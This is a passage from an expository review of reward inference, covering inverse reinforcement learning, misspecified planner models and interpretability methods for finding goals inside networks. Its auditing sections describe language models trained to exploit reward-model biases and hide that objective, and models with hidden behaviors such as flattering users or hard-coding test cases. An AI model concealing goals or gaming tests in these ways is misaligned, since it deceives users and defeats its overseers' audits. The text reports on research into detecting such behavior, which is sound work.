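where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This can be very loose. In Home and Shop, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.4, the formula gives 5.3, while the actual divergence at Home is about 0.02.

Experiments in three small grid worlds tested whether errors in the inferred reward stay small in practice. An agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer square worth 1, and it risked falling into lava because 30% of its moves went in the wrong direction. Some agents underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The observer had to infer the value of the goal. In all three worlds, the error in the inferred value grew more slowly than in proportion to the divergence between the agent's actual policy and the one the observer assumed.

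The result was similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft and the observer has to infer where the landing pad is. The simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or were still learning.

Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A neural network learned to imitate their combined play. The assumed model mixed this human policy with a nearly optimal one. The error in the inferred position fell as the human policy's share of the mixture increased.

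This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers improved the model by mixing in the policy that had generated the data. Someone modeling real people doesn't have that policy to mix in, and a change that looks like an improvement may fix one bias and make another worse.

### Options the agent never had

A model can also be wrong about what the agent could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

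The same thing can happen in Home and Shop. An agent that doesn't know about the road can only stop. An observer who thinks the agent could have walked concludes that buying is worth at most 2, as with the short-sighted agent.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grid worlds with lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them. The robot used Bayes' rule to infer how the person felt about lava and about taking longer, but it was wrong about which routes had been available. The table shows the average reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, over 24 trials of each kind.

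| Was the best route available to the person? | The robot's assumed set of routes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| yes | leaves some out | 0.04 |
| yes | includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| yes | leaves some out and includes extra ones | −0.001 |
| no | includes extra ones | 0.228 |
| no | leaves some out and includes extra ones | 2.059 |

When the best route was available to the person, the mistakes did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one, because swapping the real set with the assumed one turns every loss into an equal gain.

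The losses in the last row come from a few very bad cases. The median loss was zero, as it was for every other kind of error, but the largest was 24.7. The worst inferences happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers. Suppose somebody arrives at the Shop, finds it sold out, and leaves instead of waiting for hours in the rain. An observer who doesn't know about the stock or the rain thinks this person preferred walking there and leaving to both buying and staying at Home, when the opposite is true.

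Random sets of routes are not a realistic model of what people overlook, so Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural bias. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered staying away from it. This mistake caused a loss of 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume the person considered too many options rather than too few. If the robot leaves out worse options that the person considered, it can misread a reluctant choice and infer the opposite of what the person wants.

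### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are compatible. If potential shaping can change the reward without changing behavior, the likelihood is flat in some directions, so $c$ is zero and the bound on the error is infinite. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that only one $\theta$ fits the data best, and each of their experiments has a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. They also criticize measuring the error by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards, and call the concavity condition "rather opaque".

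This is a reason to trust the hopeful result in narrow tasks. An observer who knows what a pilot is trying to do, and lacks only the position of the landing pad, can expect a better model of the pilot to give a better estimate of that position, but there is no comparable guarantee when the goal is to learn everything a person cares about. The worst cases in Home and Shop require absurd rewards or near indifference, but a method that fits a large neural network to behavior won't exclude absurd rewards unless its designer adds that constraint.

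Inferred rewards can be badly wrong even outside the worst cases, because real models of the planner may be wrong by a lot. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming that a biased agent was Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the biases did when the observer knew about them. Even the error bound of Hong and colleagues allows a large error in the reward when the model's error is large.

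*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes researchers who made this kind of mistake even though they knew the true reward. In its grid world, ending the run in a pit is optimal only if the pit's reward is above about 7.8. With a reward of 20, fully trained agents headed for the nearest pit. With a reward of 5, undertrained agents did too, and the researchers at first blamed the reward. An observer who assumed these agents were optimal would have inferred a pit reward above 7.8.

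A more recent guarantee, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applies to several environments at once. It holds when a slightly wrong reward would explain the demonstrator's behavior in every environment the observer might use. Behavior based on the inferred reward is then about as good in new environments as the demonstrator's own, apart from error due to limited data. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal, or somewhat more or less random than the model assumes.

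The short-sighted agent doesn't meet this condition. If it is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who assumes it has foresight will infer from its choices at Home that buying is worth 0. But if somebody opens a stall at Home that sells the same goods, the agent will choose buying there over stopping 95% of the time, and the observer will infer that buying is worth 4. No single reward explains both choices under the assumed planner, so an observer who sees them can tell that the model is wrong.

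## What looking inside the agent adds

Someone who sees the agent stop at Home can't tell whether it is short-sighted or doesn't care much about the purchase. If the agent is a computer program, somebody could read the code and check whether it ever looks more than one step ahead. The theorems don't rule this out, because they only cover what can be inferred from a policy or a value function, and many different programs compute the same policy.

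### Two programs that make the same call

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what code can reveal. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of 990 pairs he could have. The odds are greatly in her favor, but Bob has been playing very confidently, as if he had the tens. Alice can fold and lose the hand, or call, in which case the better hand wins the money.

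Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor calling. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is rational in both cases because her belief about Bob's hand also differs.

Her decision could come from either of these programs:

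| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates "P_win" from | the cards | Bob's behavior |
| Calls if "P_win" is | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Program 1's goal seems to be to make money, and program 2's goal seems to be for Bob to win. An observer who saw enough hands could tell the programs apart without reading them, because program 1 ignores Bob's behavior and program 2 ignores the cards.

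But the goal of program 2 would still be uncertain. Suppose the variable "P_win" is misnamed and really holds the chance that Alice will lose, and that she thinks confident players are usually bluffing. Bob's confidence then makes the number low, and she calls because she expects to win. The code is the same under either interpretation.

### What an internal variable means

Reading the code therefore reveals Alice's goal only if the names mean what they seem to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the symbol grounding problem, the old problem of explaining what connects a symbol inside a system to the thing it stands for. Whatever symbols a person's brain uses have no labels.

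One solution is to check what the variable tracks. If "P_win" is usually high in hands that Alice goes on to win, it probably represents her chance of winning. But this assumes that her estimates are roughly right. Suppose confident players usually have strong hands, and Alice wrongly thinks they are bluffing. Her estimated chance of losing will then be low when she is about to lose. An observer would mistake it for her chance of winning and conclude that she wants to lose.

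Another solution is to show Alice Bob's cards, so the observer knows what she believes. If she still calls when she has the better hand, she seems to want the money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that people who interpret each other this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

The activations of a trained neural network, the numbers it computes as it runs, are not labeled with what they represent. Researchers often choose in advance what to look for, such as the location of a wall, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict it from the activations. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the activations down into many features, and researchers then work out what a feature means by looking at the inputs that activate it.

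### An audit of a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a goal that its researchers had given a language model. The researchers trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

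Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how AI agents did in the same game. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the objective.

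The training data helped because they described the objective in words. Some were invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for answers that recommend movies. An auditor who found these documents could connect them to the model's odd habits. This makes the reward less ambiguous only if the model adopted the goal that the documents suggest.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. The documents covered 52 biases. The later training left out five of them but still made the model exploit those five more often. We would expect this if the model had a goal of pleasing reward models and beliefs about what they score highly, but not if it had only learned a list of separate habits.

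Another goal that fits is to act the way the model thinks AI systems act, since it may have concluded from the documents that they typically have these habits. To tell which goal the model has, researchers could teach it about a bias that reward models have but that no AI system exploits.

The replicated model's objective was hard to elicit. In the original audit, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to continue a text about an AI assistant's strange behavior did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the replicated model.

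The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a movie or adding unnecessary decimals to a number. The feature was also active on the invented documents. This suggests that the habits have a common source, but doesn't show what the feature means. Before the additional training, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers already knew the objective when they picked out this feature, and weren't sure it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

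### Hidden behaviors and hidden goals

A single model provides little evidence about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering the user. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI system to write many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behavior from documents and been trained less strongly to hide it, but reduced the success rate by about 4 percentage points with models trained more strongly to hide their behavior.

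Often the agent had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this cheating. Another tool changed the activations to make models more honest, but it often made them claim faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

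Most of these audits reduce uncertainty about the policy, not the reward. An auditor who learns that a model praises only researchers from one company has learned what it does in a rare situation. The theorems assume the observer already knows this, and even then the observer can't determine why the model does it.

A model's written reasoning may also include the reasons for its actions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors without access to the activations found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. Their success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model explicitly used the bias in its written reasoning. Written reasoning largely avoids the symbol grounding problem because its words have ordinary meanings, but the auditor has to assume that the stated reasons are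 the real ones.

### Inferring the reward of a language model

Other researchers apply IRL to what language models write. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward by comparing text the models wrote before and after training.

The method represents each text $o$ as a list of features $\phi(o)$ and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$. It treats each pair of texts as a noisy comparison favoring the later text, with the same error model as for comparisons of runs. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. The wider this distribution is, the more rewards remain plausible.

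For Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the logarithm of the distribution's squared volume was −196 when the method processed the data in one round and −897 when it used five. The volume was therefore about $10^{152}$ times smaller with five rounds. That factor compounds across the model's 2,048 features, so the uncertainty about each weight was only about 16% lower on average.

The calculation can also understate the uncertainty, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights to within 0.1 but contain no information about their difference. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, its true standard deviation falls only to 0.71, but the calculation gives 0.10. Ambiguity in IRL is often like this, with one number able to rise if another falls.

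Bou and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train the original models. The reward from the first round of inference produced broken, evasive text that avoided toxic words. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

The assumptions remove most of the ambiguity before the method uses any text. Writing a text counts as a single step, so there are no dynamics for the model to be wrong about and no later rewards to separate from immediate ones. The assumed model of errors fixes the planner. Only the ambiguity in the weights remains, and the data can reduce it. The method also assumes that training moved the model toward texts with a higher reward, so it recovers the reward the trainers used, which need not be a goal the model has.

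*Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that earlier work of this kind typically weights all pairs of texts equally and has the usual ambiguity of IRL. Its method turns failures into constraints that the inferred reward must satisfy, and the paper proves that this rules out some wrong rewards. But such constraints narrow down the possible rewards under an assumed planner and provide no evidence that the planner is right.

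### Maps and plans inside networks

If researchers could find an agent's beliefs separately from its goal, they could tell a mistake from a preference. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a goal square on a grid, so they knew its intended goal. They then used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. About 70% of the squares in these maps were correct, and the maps usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

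On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were correct on its own map, which suggests that these errors came from false beliefs and not from a different goal. The figure was above 80% in fairly open grids but only 37% in mazes. Because there are just four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes match a wrong map by chance.

This interpretation assumes that the probe finds the map the model uses. The evidence for this is mixed. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid but only 82.5% on the reconstructed one, so the true grid predicted its moves better. Arghal and colleagues suggest the probe loses information by choosing one position each for the model and the goal even when the model is unsure.

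They also tried to change the map by copying in activations from a run where the model or the goal was somewhere else. At the positions where the probes could read the map, replacing one layer's activations had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer, either where the model reads the grid or just before it chooses a move. Replacing all the activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't locate a separate belief or goal.

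Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had more success with plans in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Probes could predict from the network's activations which squares the player would later step on and which way it would push each box.

The researchers then edited these plans. In 200 levels, the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and normally took the short one. The researchers changed the network's activations to represent the player never stepping on the short path and starting along the long one. When they made this change in the last layer, the player solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. Similar edits to a box's planned route worked 80.6% of the time,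 compared with 4.1% for random changes.

This reduces ambiguity about the planner, since a network that only reacted to the present position would have no plan to edit. It also shows that the plan is at least partly separate from the goal, because the player still put every box on a target. But behavior alone doesn't establish what the edit changed. A player would also take the long path if it believed the short one was blocked, or if it disliked the short one. The main reason to call what changed a plan is that the researchers trained the probes on the player's own later moves.

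Part of the network's knowledge of the dynamics may be separate too. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar Sokoban network plans. Some of its activations store the direction in which it will push a box from each square. The connections between these activations represent how each push changes the box's position. The network uses these connections to extend plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to remove the last steps of a plan that fails. This finding reduces the ambiguity about the dynamics if the connections represent what the network expects a push to do.

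### From value estimates to rewards

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding two small groups of neurons in language models. "Value neurons" predict the value of the present state, and "dopamine neurons" predict the error in that value after each step,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step. A value alone doesn't separate the reward from what the agent expects to happen next. But if an observer can read both the error and the values, and knows $\gamma$, the reward follows:

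$$r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s').$$

In Home and Shop, this would separate agents that have the same values but different beliefs. Home is worth 2 and the Shop is worth 4, so the error on arriving at the Shop is $r + 0.5 \times 4 - 2 = r$. The original agent expected to arrive, so its error is 0. The agent that enjoys walking and expected the road to lead nowhere has an error of 2, because it enjoys the walk and also finds the Shop.

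The formula works only if the neurons represent the agent's own values. Researchers looking for value neurons first have to choose a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, and then look for neurons that predict it. The paper supports its labels with experiments that intervene on the neurons, and also uses the value neurons to predict how confident a model is before it answers. But confidence is a belief about the chance of success and, like the variable "P_win" in the poker programs, would be just as useful to a system that was trying to fail.

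### Whether there is a reward to find

A network may not contain a separate reward. Training typically depends only on a network's outputs, so the network doesn't need to store rewards separately from how to obtain them. A network for Home and Shop could store only "walk" and "buy". It could also store the advantages of the four actions, 0, −1, 0 and −4, which already combine the rewards with the dynamics.

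An agent that pursues many different goals has to represent its current goal, because it has to act differently for each one. The Sokoban networks always have the same goal, so they don't have to represent it. Researchers found plans and part of a model of the dynamics inside these networks, but not a reward.

Some behavior may not come from a single goal. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids. The language model picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. The model may have no internal reward for keys, even though an observer could describe its behavior as coming from a small one.

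Experiments can test whether a network has a separate reward. If some part of the network works as a reward, changing it should change behavior wherever that reward matters, without changing the network's beliefs or planning. Suppose researchers find a number inside the Boltzmann-rational agent that they think is its reward of 4 for buying. Before any change, the agent walks 73% of the time and buys 98% of the time. The table shows what should happen if they reduce the number, depending on what it represents.

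| What the number is | Change | Walks | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| the reward for buying | 4 to 1 | 38% | 73% |
| a stored preference for buying over leaving | 4 to 1 | 73% | 73% |
| the believed chance that the road is open | 1 to 0.25 | 38% | 98% |
| the discount factor | 0.5 to 0.125 | 38% | 98% |

Only a change to the reward affects both choices, because the agent looks ahead to the purchase when it decides whether to walk. The last two rows are identical, but a second road to the Shop would make them differ, because a lower discount factor would make both roads less attractive, while a belief about the first road would change only that road's appeal.

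An edit that has the predicted effects in many new situations is good evidence for a separate reward. The Sokoban edits passed this kind of test for plans, but none of these studies reports a comparable test for a reward. A failed edit is weaker evidence against one, because a network may store the same information in several places. This may be why the single-layer edits to the language model's map failed.

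Even a successful edit would not show whether the agent is trying to obtain the reward or avoid it. An anti-rational agent would respond to a change in its reward for buying from −4 to −1 exactly as the original agent responds to a change from 4 to 1. Researchers who had found the number and could predict the effect of every edit would still need a normative assumption to decide which of the two agents they were studying.
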